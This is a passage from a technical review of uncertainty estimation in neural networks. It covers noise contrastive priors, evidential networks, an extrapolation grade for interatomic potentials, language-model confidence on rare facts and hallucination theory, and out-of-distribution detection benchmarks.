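Instead of measuring distance, one can train a network to be uncertain outside the data. *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty* adds random noise to each training input and a second term to the loss:

loss = −log p(y | x) + γ · KL(wide Gaussian ‖ prediction at x + noise)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, and γ sets the weight of the new term. The wide Gaussian is centred on the correct answer for x, so the term increases the predicted uncertainty without pulling the prediction away from that answer. In the Bayesian version, the extra uncertainty applies to the predicted mean, so it counts as epistemic.

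The paper tests this on a noisy sine curve with training data in only two bands. Each network started with ten labeled points and repeatedly selected another to label. A mean-field network was overconfident outside the bands and selected less informative points. With the new term, its uncertainty rose smoothly with distance from the data, and its error fell as labels were added.

The method relies on uncertainty spreading beyond the perturbed inputs. In one dimension, noise easily moves inputs into a gap in the data. Adding noise to a photograph mostly produces static, and the network's response to static is a poor guide to its response to a clear picture of an unknown object. A related method, outlier exposure, trains on real images from other sources instead. Some perturbed inputs also land in dense regions, where the two terms of the loss conflict, so the result depends on γ and the size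 of the noise.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs a distribution over class probabilities, usually a Dirichlet distribution, which is specified by one positive number per class. With two classes, the numbers (9, 1) and (90, 10) both give the first class an average probability of 0.9. The standard deviation of that probability is 0.09 in the first case and 0.03 in the second, as if the estimates were based on ten and a hundred relevant examples, respectively. Ideally, the numbers would be small where data is sparse.

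But the network has to learn these numbers from ordinary labels. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that no meaningful loss function trains it to output numbers that faithfully represent its epistemic uncertainty.

For ordinary probabilities, such losses exist. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a forecaster minimizes the expected squared error by reporting 0.7. Now suppose the forecaster should report a whole distribution Q over the coin's possible probabilities of heads. Let L(R, y) be the loss for reporting R when the toss comes out as y. A forecaster who believes Q expects the loss

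E over p from Q [ p · L(R, heads) + (1 − p) · L(R, tails) ]

The expression inside the brackets is linear in p, so the average depends on Q only through the mean of p. One forecaster may be sure that the coin is fair, while another may think its probability of heads is either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance. Both expect heads half the time, so every possible report has the same expected loss for both of them. Their epistemic uncertainty differs, so no loss can make the honest report uniquely best for each.

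Many of the losses in use average an ordinary loss over the reported distribution. With squared error, this adds the distribution's variance to the expected loss, so the loss is lowest when the distribution has no spread. To prevent this, designers add a penalty for moving away from the flat distribution. The spread then depends on the strength of the penalty rather than on how many examples the network has seen. In line with this, *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) found that these losses encourage more or less confidence than is warranted, and that the reported uncertainty doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Meneghini and colleagues later saw the same on growing graphs.

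The argument applies only to losses that use one label at a time. Two tosses of the same coin give the same result half the time if the coin is fair, but 82% of the time if its probability of heads is 0.9 or 0.1. A loss that used both tosses could therefore distinguish a belief that the coin is fair from a belief that it is biased one way or the other, but most datasets have one label per input. The argument also does not apply to uncertainty that comes from somewhere other than the loss, such as a distance to the training data.

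Some evidential networks therefore borrow from the distance methods. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) adds spectral normalization and a density fitted to the features. But adding a density does not guarantee success. In Hofman and colleagues' ImageNet test, PostNet, an earlier network that derives its evidence from feature density, had an AUROC of only 0.55 on similar images and 0.56 on dissimilar ones. A standard evidential network scored 0.74 on both, below a single ordinary network.

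### An extrapolation grade for atoms

Materials scientists already use feature distance. Pretrained interatomic potentials predict energies and forces, as the carbon networks did, and now cover much of the periodic table. Most give no warning when a simulation leaves their training data. *A latent-space extrapolation grade built into graph atomic cluster expansion foundation potentials* (Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz, 2026) adds such a warning for each atom.

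They group the features of the training atoms into clusters, separately for each element. A new atom's features z go to the nearest cluster, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and the grade is

γ = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)) / θ

The numerator is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. The threshold θ lies near the top of the range of distances within the cluster, so that 2–5% of all training atoms have a grade above 1.

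The choice of features mattered more than the formula. The last hidden layer is a common choice, but in this model it depends on only 17 numbers. When an atom has seven or more neighbours, their positions can vary in more than 17 independent ways, so the architecture causes feature collapse, in which different surroundings can have identical features.

The alternative was the model's full description of an atom's surroundings, 7,194 numbers that a random projection reduced to 128. The grade computed from this description followed the errors better but missed stretched crystals, because all these numbers shrink towards zero as neighbours move out of range, and zero lay inside the broad training distribution. Lysogorskiy and colleagues solved this by scaling each description to the same length and adding the logarithm of the original length as a separate feature. The table shows the rank correlation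 between uncertainty and force error.

| Source of the uncertainty | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Detects stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden layer | 0.18 | 0.47 | Yes |
| Full description, projected | 0.38 | 0.60 | No |
| The same, with length separate | 0.38 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.72 | 0.85 | Yes |

The ensemble was clearly better at ranking errors, but it requires training and running three models. The grade increases a simulation's computation by anywhere from under 1% to about 6%.

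In a test of a larger pretrained model, 28.9% of the atoms in an unfamiliar dataset had grades above 1. The average force error was 8.4 eV/Å for those atoms, partly because of some extreme cases, and 0.12 eV/Å for the rest. After training that included that dataset, the share fell to 3.0%. A drop is the desired result, but it follows partly from the method, which always sets the threshold so that only a few percent of training atoms exceed it.

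The grade is less useful close to the training data. On a benchmark for discovering new materials, rejecting every structure with a grade above 1 removed a fifth of the structures and lowered the average energy error only from 17.7 to 16.3 meV per atom. The grade was more helpful for collecting training data. Lysogorskiy and colleagues steered simulations of aluminium towards high grades and trained on the results, which gave about half the force error of ordinary sampling on liquid aluminium. Below about 700 K, ordinary sampling gave slightly better results.

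### Distance and meaning

The main objection to all these methods is that distance between pixels or features need not match difference in meaning. Van Amersfoort and colleagues raise it themselves with an example like the one about feature collapse. The inputs x₁ and x₂ normally lie within a few units of zero, the class depends only on x₁, and the new input is (1, 1000). The network should flag the patient if x₂ is a medical measurement, but should ignore x₂ if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The training data is the same in both cases, so the network cannot learn from it which distance matters.

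Liu and colleagues argue that their two bounds usually lead to a meaningful distance, because the upper bound limits how much meaningless pixel changes affect the features and the lower bound ensures that meaningful changes do affect them. However, the proof for residual layers applies to distance between raw inputs, which for images means distance between pixel values. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many pixel values without changing what it shows. If L₁ and L₂ are close together, that shift has to change the features about as much as a change in content that is equally large in pixels. If they are far apart, the network can learn a more meaningful distance, but it can also come very close to collapse. The inequality alone therefore can't guarantee a meaningful distance.

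A better reply is to build knowledge of the subject into the features. Convolutional networks largely ignore where an object appears in an image, and the descriptions in the interatomic potential don't change when the whole group of atoms rotates. For sentences, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, recommend comparing texts by meaning rather than by the number of edits that separate them. This approach still requires a good measure of meaningful similarity, which is much harder to find for photographs and text than for atoms.

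Even with a good measure of distance, a network should not always be maximally uncertain far from the data. Liu and colleagues justify distance awareness with a worst-case argument that if the correct answers outside the training data could be anything, the safest prediction gives every class the same probability. They acknowledge that this can be too cautious. For example, a pickup truck belongs to none of the classes in CIFAR-10, but "truck" is still a more sensible answer than equal probabilities for all ten classes.

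## Are language models less sure about what their training text rarely covered?

For text, one can measure sparsity without a measure of distance by counting how often a word, name or fact occurs in the training data. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. If the training text rarely states a fact, the model should be uncertain about it. But a reader may not see this uncertainty, because a model can give an answer a low probability and still state it without hedging.

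### What is rare in text

Most things appear rarely in a language model's training text. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing how language models acquire knowledge, includes a training corpus of 3.6 billion tokens. In that corpus, 993,000 entities (people, places, works and so on) have exactly one hyperlink pointing to them, and only 13,000 have more than 1,000. Even coverage of countries is very uneven. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counted the names of 215 countries and territories in the training text of an open model, OLMo 2. A few, such as the United States and France, appear very often, but the vast majority appear far less.

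Counting how often a name appears in the training text is not enough to tell how well the text covers a particular fact, because a player's name may occur thousands of times and the player's birthplace only once. A fact can also be common in English text and almost absent from text in another language.

*LongTail-Swap* (2025) found that language models were much less accurate on rare words than on common ones, but their accuracy stayed well above chance even for words that occurred only once in training. Either a word's parts reveal some of its meaning, or the model learns something from a single exposure.

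### Where to look for the uncertainty

Next-token probabilities are the easiest measure of a model's uncertainty to obtain, but they mix uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about how to phrase it. If a model gives "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The city of Paris" a probability of one third each, the entropy over phrasings is 1.58 bits, but the entropy over meanings is zero. To estimate uncertainty over meanings, one can sample several answers and check how many agree in meaning. One can also ask the model whether it can answer.

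The three measures can give very different results. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed films, who performed songs and where basketball players were born. They tested how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones, using a threshold tuned on other questions. They balanced the numbers of right and wrong answers where one kind dominated.

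| Measure of confidence | Average on wrong answers | Answers sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.77 | 77% |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.32 | 77% |
| The model's own statement | 0.49 | 63% |

When answers were wrong, agreement among answers was much lower than token probability, but it was no better at separating wrong answers from right ones. Much of the difference between the two measures is therefore a difference in scale, which recalibration can fix.

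None of these measures separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, because each uses a single model. Even with an ensemble, missing knowledge could be misread as aleatoric uncertainty, as it was with Young's ensemble. This would happen if every model gave all 365 dates the same probability for an unknown birthday.

### Confidence falls more slowly than accuracy

A language model's accuracy on a fact depends on how often the fact occurred in its training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that this frequency strongly predicted recall across languages and from early in training.

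There is some evidence that confidence also rises with token frequency. *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that the average confidence of the model LLaDA rose from 0.68 for the rarest group of tokens shown to 0.88 for the most common. But common tokens include words like "the", which grammar makes easy to predict, so this is weak evidence that models are less sure about rarely covered facts.

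The results of Ni and colleagues are more directly about facts. They had no access to the models' training data, so they estimated how well known an entity is by how many languages have a Wikipedia page about it. By that measure, the films were the best known and the basketball players the least. Each cell gives accuracy, then average confidence.

| Model | Films | Songs | Basketball players |
|---|---|---|---|
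| GPT-3.5 | 0.94 / 0.99 | 0.72 / 0.95 | 0.35 / 0.79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.79 | 0.13 / 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.21 / 0.75 | 0.12 / 0.79 | 0.04 / 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.44 / 0.88 | 0.19 / 0.84 | 0.08 / 0.80 |

Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy was 82% lower for basketball players than for films, while its confidence was 9% lower. The 7B version's confidence was slightly higher for basketball players. All of these models are small or old by current standards, so the numbers may differ for the best models of 2026.

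Ni and colleagues' measure of confidence exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it averages the probabilities of an answer's tokens, and the later tokens of a name are often easy to predict once the first is given. If a model gives "San" a probability of 0.3 and then "Francisco" a probability of 1, the average is 0.65, but the whole answer has a probability of only 0.3. The three sets of questions also ask about different kinds of facts, and a birthplace may be harder to learn than a director for reasons other than popularity.

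Comparisons within one set avoid the second problem. Among the films, the correlation between a film's popularity and accuracy was between 0.09 and 0.32, depending on the model, after adjusting for the popularity of the correct answer and how often the film and director appear together. Confidence was also lower for obscure films, but the correlation with popularity was weak, between 0.09 and 0.14 after the corresponding adjustment for the answer the model gave.

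Ni and colleagues also trained a small network to predict from a model's confidence whether its answer was right. Adding the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject of the question and the answer as an input raised the AUROC from 0.835 to 0.876. This suggests that the models' confidence does not fully reflect how much text supports an answer.

When the models were wrong, they tended to name something famous. GPT-3.5's wrong birthplaces had pages in a median of 186 languages, compared with 75 for the correct ones, and it gave the same cities repeatedly. Image classifiers similarly drift towards a constant guess on unfamiliar inputs. But a good constant guess would spread its probability over many cities, whereas GPT-3.5's average confidence on these questions was 0.79.

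Rarity in the training text doesn't explain every answer that a model invents. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) asked models for the numerical codes of medical concepts and found a correlation of only −0.04 between how common a concept was and how often the models invented a code for it. But the study measured how common concepts were by counting them in 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, and a diagnosis can be common in hospitals while its code rarely appears in training text.

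### Facts that appear only once

A language model can give false answers without being overconfident. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model with well-calibrated probabilities will still produce falsehoods, at a rate close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training data. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive questions and can answer "I don't know", using birthdays as their main example.

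1. The training data consists of N examples, each a question about someone's birthday with either the correct date or "I don't know". The singleton rate is the share of examples that give a date for a person whose date appears nowhere else in the data.
2. This share estimates how often a new example would give a date for a person the data has not covered. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. Loosely, if many facts made it into the data only once, many others must have just missed it.
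3. Nothing in the data helps with a missing birthday, so any date the model gives is wrong with a probability of 364/365.
4. A model that imitates its training text gives dates about as often as the text does. It will therefore also give dates for people it knows nothing about, and nearly all of these will be wrong.

The theorem makes this precise. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

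where E is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, here 364, and δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces answers that it rates as more probable than 1/E and how often such answers occur in the training distribution. Ordinary pretraining should keep δ small, because otherwise the model could reduce its loss just by rescaling those probabilities.

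If there are 100 million examples, the singleton rate is 20% and δ is zero, the bound is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, so at least 18% of the model's responses are false. With a million examples the bound falls to about 8%, and with 10,000 it is below zero, because the third term alone is 0.9. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to the singleton rate, so the bound is nearly exact for large N.

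The model in this example can be exactly as uncertain as it should be, giving every date a probability of 1/365 for an unknown person. But it has to pick one date when it generates text, and the reader sees the same "3 July" whether its probability was 0.003 or 0.99.

The proof assumes the facts are arbitrary, so no pattern in the data helps to guess a missing one. This is roughly true of birthdays but not of birthplaces, since a name often hints at a country. The proof also assumes that the training data is free of errors, that each fact has only one phrasing, and that users ask the same mix of questions as the training data contains. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these last three assumptions fail. *Innovation* (2026) notes a gap in the 2023 version. Without an extra assumption about the facts' probabilities, that version guarantees nothing once the corpus is large enough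 relative to the number of statements it leaves out.

A model can avoid the bound by giving up calibration. For instance, a system that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise returns "I don't know" never makes an error, but its output poorly imitates its training text.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained very simple models to predict each item in a film record from the one before it. As the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records the models generated rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which may explain why the slope was a half rather than one. They then deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training data. In language models fine-tuned on short biographies, this reduced false statements by up to 40% without lowering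 accuracy.

### What further training does

The argument about once-seen facts concerns pretraining, when a model learns to imitate text. Developers then train the model further to be a useful assistant, which can damage its calibration. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and clearly less so after reinforcement learning. The models that Ni and colleagues found overconfident in 2025 had all been through this further training.

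Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models encourages guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either an error or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than admitting uncertainty. They propose that each question include an explicit penalty for wrong answers. If the penalty is 9 points, an answer with confidence c earns c − 9(1 − c) points on average, which is positive only if c exceeds 0.9. The version of the paper published in *Nature* is titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

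A model's output on questions it can't answer also depends on a small part of its later training data. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on four-option multiple-choice questions. In one version, the correct answers to questions that were hard for the pretrained model were spread evenly over A to D. In another, they were always B or C. On new, equally hard questions, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over all four letters, and the second model's approached half B and half C.

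They repeated this with open trivia questions. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions increasingly gave that answer to new unfamiliar questions too. A control model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels, assigned at random to familiar and unfamiliar questions, and its abstentions were unrelated to which questions it could answer. Teaching a model to abstain therefore requires knowing which training questions it can't answer.

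Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. The reward was 2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options earned −1.75 on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also earned −3, but abstained when doing so earned 0. However, Kang and colleagues defined a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model did badly on it, so these questions may just be difficult rather than rare in the training text.

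### Recognizing a name

A model can abstain on the right questions only if something inside it distinguishes questions it can answer correctly from those it can't. Researchers look for such signals with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Each component acts as a detector for something, such as a topic.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used this method to find components that respond to whether a model recognizes an entity, such as an athlete or a film. Changing their activity made the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about ones it didn't. The components were found in the pretrained model but also controlled refusals in the chat version, so fine-tuning seems to have reused an existing signal.

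In 2025, interpretability researchers at Anthropic traced how this might work in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" components is active by default when a user asks a question. If the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, components that represent a known entity suppress this default, and the model answers "basketball". The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't suppress it, so the model declines to name a sport. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" components for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

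The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had activated some of the known-entity components weakly, but enough to suppress the refusal. When the researchers turned those components down far enough, the model declined to answer. It had declined without this intervention when asked about a less famous researcher. The mechanism therefore tracks the familiarity of the name more closely than the amount of text supporting the answer, which fits the behaviour that Ni and colleagues measured without examining the model's internals.

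This account is based on a few prompts in one model, and only strong interventions had an effect. Activating the "unknown name" components did not stop the model from answering about Michael Jordan, so the account leaves out at least part of the mechanism.

For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) combined pieces of real terms and names into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "Delta Air train crash", and kept only those that never occur in a corpus of 3.4 billion documents. Any information a model gives about them is therefore almost certainly false. When asked directly whether such a term existed, Gemini 3.6 Flash denied it or expressed doubt 94% of the time. When asked what the term meant, it made up an answer 42% of the time. The model could evidently recognize most of the terms as unknown, but often didn't use this ability when the question assumed they existed.

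Larger models did not reliably invent fewer answers. When asked for the location of a made-up event or place, Qwen 3 models invented answers less often as they grew to 14 billion parameters, where the rate was 16%, but the rate rose to 43% at 32 billion. The models that abstained most on invented terms also tended to abstain more on real, common ones, so their good scores may partly reflect a general tendency to abstain.

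Jung and Gonen propose using invented terms as a stand-in for rare ones. Across 64 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, the abstention rate on invented terms correlated at 0.78 with the rate on rare terms (at most 15 occurrences in the corpus) and at 0.31 with the rate on common terms (at least 500). This shows that models treat rare and invented terms alike, but not whether they abstain often enough on either.

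### New subjects and unusual text

Ni and colleagues tested whether confidence calibrated on one subject stays calibrated on others. They used a small network that turns a model's confidence into a probability of being right. On new questions of the same type, the network's calibration error was 0.03 and its AUROC was 0.835. On a different type, such as when it was trained on films and tested on basketball players, the calibration error was 0.14 and the AUROC was 0.828. The network ranked answers by reliability almost as well on the different type, but its probabilities were less accurate, though still far better than the uncorrected ones, which had a calibration error of 0.51.

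Another idea is to count how many of a model's internal components an input activates, rather than examine the model's answers. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, suggest that unfamiliar text should activate more components because no small set of learned concepts describes it well. They compared English text, program code and random tokens in two models.

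| Text | GPT-2 Small, average | GPT-2 Small, maximum | Gemma 2B, average | Gemma 2B, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52 | 165 | 60 | 237 |
| Code | 60 | 203 | 64 | 382 |
| Random tokens | 79 | 419 | 78 | 3,840 |

The average counts rose in both models, but random tokens raised most counts together in GPT-2 and produced a few extremely high ones in Gemma. The counts for code overlapped heavily with those for English. If the counts were roughly Gaussian, the published averages and spreads would give an AUROC of about 0.62 for GPT-2 and 0.56 for Gemma, only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance.

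Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal suggest an alarm for inputs that activate more than 500 components. It would never have gone off for GPT-2, whose highest count was 419, and it would have missed most of the random tokens in Gemma, which averaged 78. The study also didn't test rare facts. A question about an obscure person's birthday is ordinary English, and there is no evidence yet that it would activate more components than a question about Einstein's.

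## Does high uncertainty identify inputs from a different distribution?

The number of active components in a language model barely separated program code from English. Uncertainty scores for images usually do better, and researchers have tested them far more often. A detector for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs gives each input a score and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. It can wrongly flag a familiar input or miss an unfamiliar one, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

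AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, whereas FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. A detector can have a fairly good AUROC but a poor FPR@95. For example, if the scores for familiar and OOD inputs are both Gaussian with the same standard deviation, an AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to an FPR@95 of 68%, an AUROC of 0.90 to 43%, and an AUROC of 0.99 to 5%.

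Statistical theory gives the best possible score for this task. As Paplhám and colleagues point out, it is the ratio

p_OOD(x) / p_familiar(x)

which compares how likely the input x is under each distribution. No other score catches more OOD inputs at the same rate of false alarms. The ratio does not depend on which classes a network has learned or how well it predicts them. It does depend on the OOD distribution, which nobody knows in advance, so a network's uncertainty can only be a stand-in for it.

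### Benchmark results

Many researchers consider uncertainty a good proxy for whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), and Valdenegro-Toro writes that it should be the "premier method" for OOD detection. Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022) reported an early favourable result in *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*. They trained a Bayesian neural network to estimate the brightness of an event in synthetic images. Its epistemic uncertainty was higher for images that were poorly represented in the training data. This uncertainty also detected images with unusual noise or a second image laid on top about as well as a generative adversarial network's discriminator, which is trained specifically to recognize fakes.

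Later results on photographs are more mixed. The table shows AUROCs from the 2026 benchmark by Hofman and colleagues for near (similar) and far (dissimilar) OOD images. The credal wrapper builds a set of plausible probability distributions from an ensemble's predictions and uses the size of that set to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
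|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Single network, temperature-scaled | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

All of these scores are well above chance, but on ImageNet the methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty do only slightly better than a single network. On near images, temperature scaling, which adds no information about the training data, does slightly better than the ensemble.

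AUROC depends more on the choice of test images than on the choice among these methods. The near score for ImageNet is an average over two image collections. The ensemble's AUROC was 0.849 on NINCO, where every image was checked to make sure it showed no training class. It was 0.717 on SSB-hard, which contains the classes easiest to confuse with the training classes.

How well disagreement identifies inputs from a different distribution also depends on how it is measured. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) compared three measures on networks trained on CIFAR-10. Mutual information did best, with AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.87. A measure that counts only disagreement about the most likely class scored between 0.70 and 0.83, because it is zero whenever all the models give the same class the highest probability.

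Their ensemble had an AUROC of 0.860 on CIFAR-100, while the 2026 benchmark reports 0.901 for the same datasets, architecture and measure. Differences in training can therefore matter more than the choice between a single network and an ensemble.

A flawed benchmark can also make a detector look much worse than it is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a class from the training data among the images labeled as out-of-distribution in a near-OOD benchmark. Correcting this error raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

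### "Which label?" and "from elsewhere?"

Li and colleagues argue that the problem is more basic than the choice of benchmark or scoring rule. A classifier's uncertainty indicates how unsure it is about which of its known labels to assign, whereas OOD detection is meant to determine whether the input came from a different distribution. Uncertainty can therefore be high for a familiar but ambiguous image and low for an unfamiliar image that strongly resembles a known class.

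ImageNet photographs often show objects from several of the dataset's classes. A network should be unsure how to label a photograph of a desk with a keyboard and a coffee mug on it, even though the photograph comes from the training distribution. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such images and showed that networks were much less certain about them than about other ImageNet images. When they tried to use uncertainty to separate these ambiguous images from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from classes outside the training set, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

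Uncertainty can be low for inputs from a different distribution. Networks trained on ImageNet were often highly confident about pictures of striped surfaces, and scores based on their outputs were about as good as chance at identifying these pictures as coming from a different distribution. In a smaller example, a network trained to tell cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

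Li and colleagues tested 14 pretrained models on three collections of OOD images, using four scores based on the models' outputs. With thresholds set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, the average share of OOD images wrongly accepted (FPR@95) was 66.5% for the highest class probability and above 60% for each of the other scores.

They also tested a language model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another. Its FPR@95 was at least 95% on sentence pairs taken from image captions. This is weaker evidence of a failure, because the caption pairs use the same three labels as the training data. If the model classifies them correctly, there is little reason for its uncertainty to be high.

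Measuring distance between features does not avoid the problem, because of feature collapse. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

Even when the features contain the difference, it may be unclear which of them a detector should use. For ImageNet models, Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that worked best for a particular OOD collection, which raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on other collections, so choosing them requires knowing what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

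Li and colleagues call part of the remaining error irreducible. They estimate this part by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and OOD images, which no real detector could do, and counting the images it still misclassifies. "Irreducible" is somewhat too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate some of the images that the linear one confuses.

### More familiar data

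Li and colleagues object to using epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs, because it still concerns labels. It excludes uncertainty that more data cannot remove, so it might avoid the confusion with ambiguous images. But as familiar data accumulates, the posterior over the weights narrows, and in the limit the model becomes certain of its weights. It then has no epistemic uncertainty with which to flag unfamiliar inputs.

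They demonstrated this with a fixed ResNet-18, an image network pretrained on ImageNet. They trained a linear layer on its features to recognize airplanes, dogs and trucks, and used a Laplace approximation to estimate the uncertainty in that layer. As the training set grew, OOD detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary network with a single set of weights.

The experiment shows that good epistemic uncertainty about labels does not always make a good detector, but the decline is not inevitable. A linear layer on fixed features has few ways to fit the familiar data and still give different predictions elsewhere. In Young's example with two places, no amount of familiar data changed the correct epistemic uncertainty at the other place. Training a whole network on more data can also improve its features, and Fellaji and Pennerath's large networks became better at detecting house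 numbers when trained on more CIFAR-10 images.

### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

A more direct remedy is to show the network some unfamiliar inputs during training. Outlier exposure adds a term to the loss that rewards even predictions on a separate collection of images, the outliers:

loss = average of −log p(y | x) over familiar data + α · average of −(1/K) Σ log p(k | x′) over outliers

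K is the number of classes, the sum runs over all of them, and α sets the weight of the new term. With ten classes, a prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others gives a loss of 4.15 on an outlier, while a prediction of 0.1 for every class gives the minimum loss, 2.30. The network therefore learns to make uncertain predictions on the outliers, and it may do the same on other unfamiliar images.

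Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 this way, using photographs from a larger collection as outliers. Detection improved on most collections of new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. The network also became less accurate on familiar images. Under covariate shift, such as blurred or noisy photographs of the ten known classes, its accuracy was more than 10% lower than with ordinary training.

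One can instead train the network with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which are more like porcupines. Valdenegro-Toro likewise warns that a detector trained on one set of outliers will probably do well on that set and fail on different ones. The approach is therefore more promising for a factory camera with a short list of known faults than for a car on public roads.

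### Modelling the inputs

If a classifier's uncertainty is about labels, it seems natural to model the inputs themselves and flag those with a low probability density. In *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) argue for treating uncertainty about the inputs, or "domain uncertainty", as a third kind alongside aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They tested an ensemble of five networks on a mixture of CIFAR-10 images and house numbers, and its epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher on the house numbers. That result seems to depend on how the ensemble was trained, because the ensemble in the 2026 benchmark separated the same two datasets with an AUROC of 0.948.

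A density model supplies only the denominator of the ideal ratio. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a Gaussian centred at 0 and OOD inputs follow a Gaussian centred at 2, both with variance 1. The correct density of the familiar inputs ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. Ranking them by x gives 0.92, the best possible, because OOD inputs mostly lie to the right. A density model could match this ranking only if its centre were infinitely far to the left, where it would fit the familiar data very poorly.

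*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that low density is the best possible score if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the input space, because the numerator of the ratio is then constant.

But "evenly" depends on how the inputs are represented. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so all have the same density. If we record the square of each input instead, the density becomes 5 at the point that used to be 0.1 and 0.56 at the point that used to be 0.9. The first input now looks nine times as typical as the second, though neither has changed. For this reason, Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, conclude that density works only under strong assumptions, which researchers should state openly. The ideal ratio does not have this problem,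 because a change of representation multiplies both densities by the same factor.

Density can also reflect differences that are irrelevant to the task. For example, if a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, but the cats belong to 10 breeds and the dogs to 1,000, a model that captures each breed's frequency would give a typical dog one hundredth the density of a typical cat. This difference doesn't help someone who wants to detect other animals.

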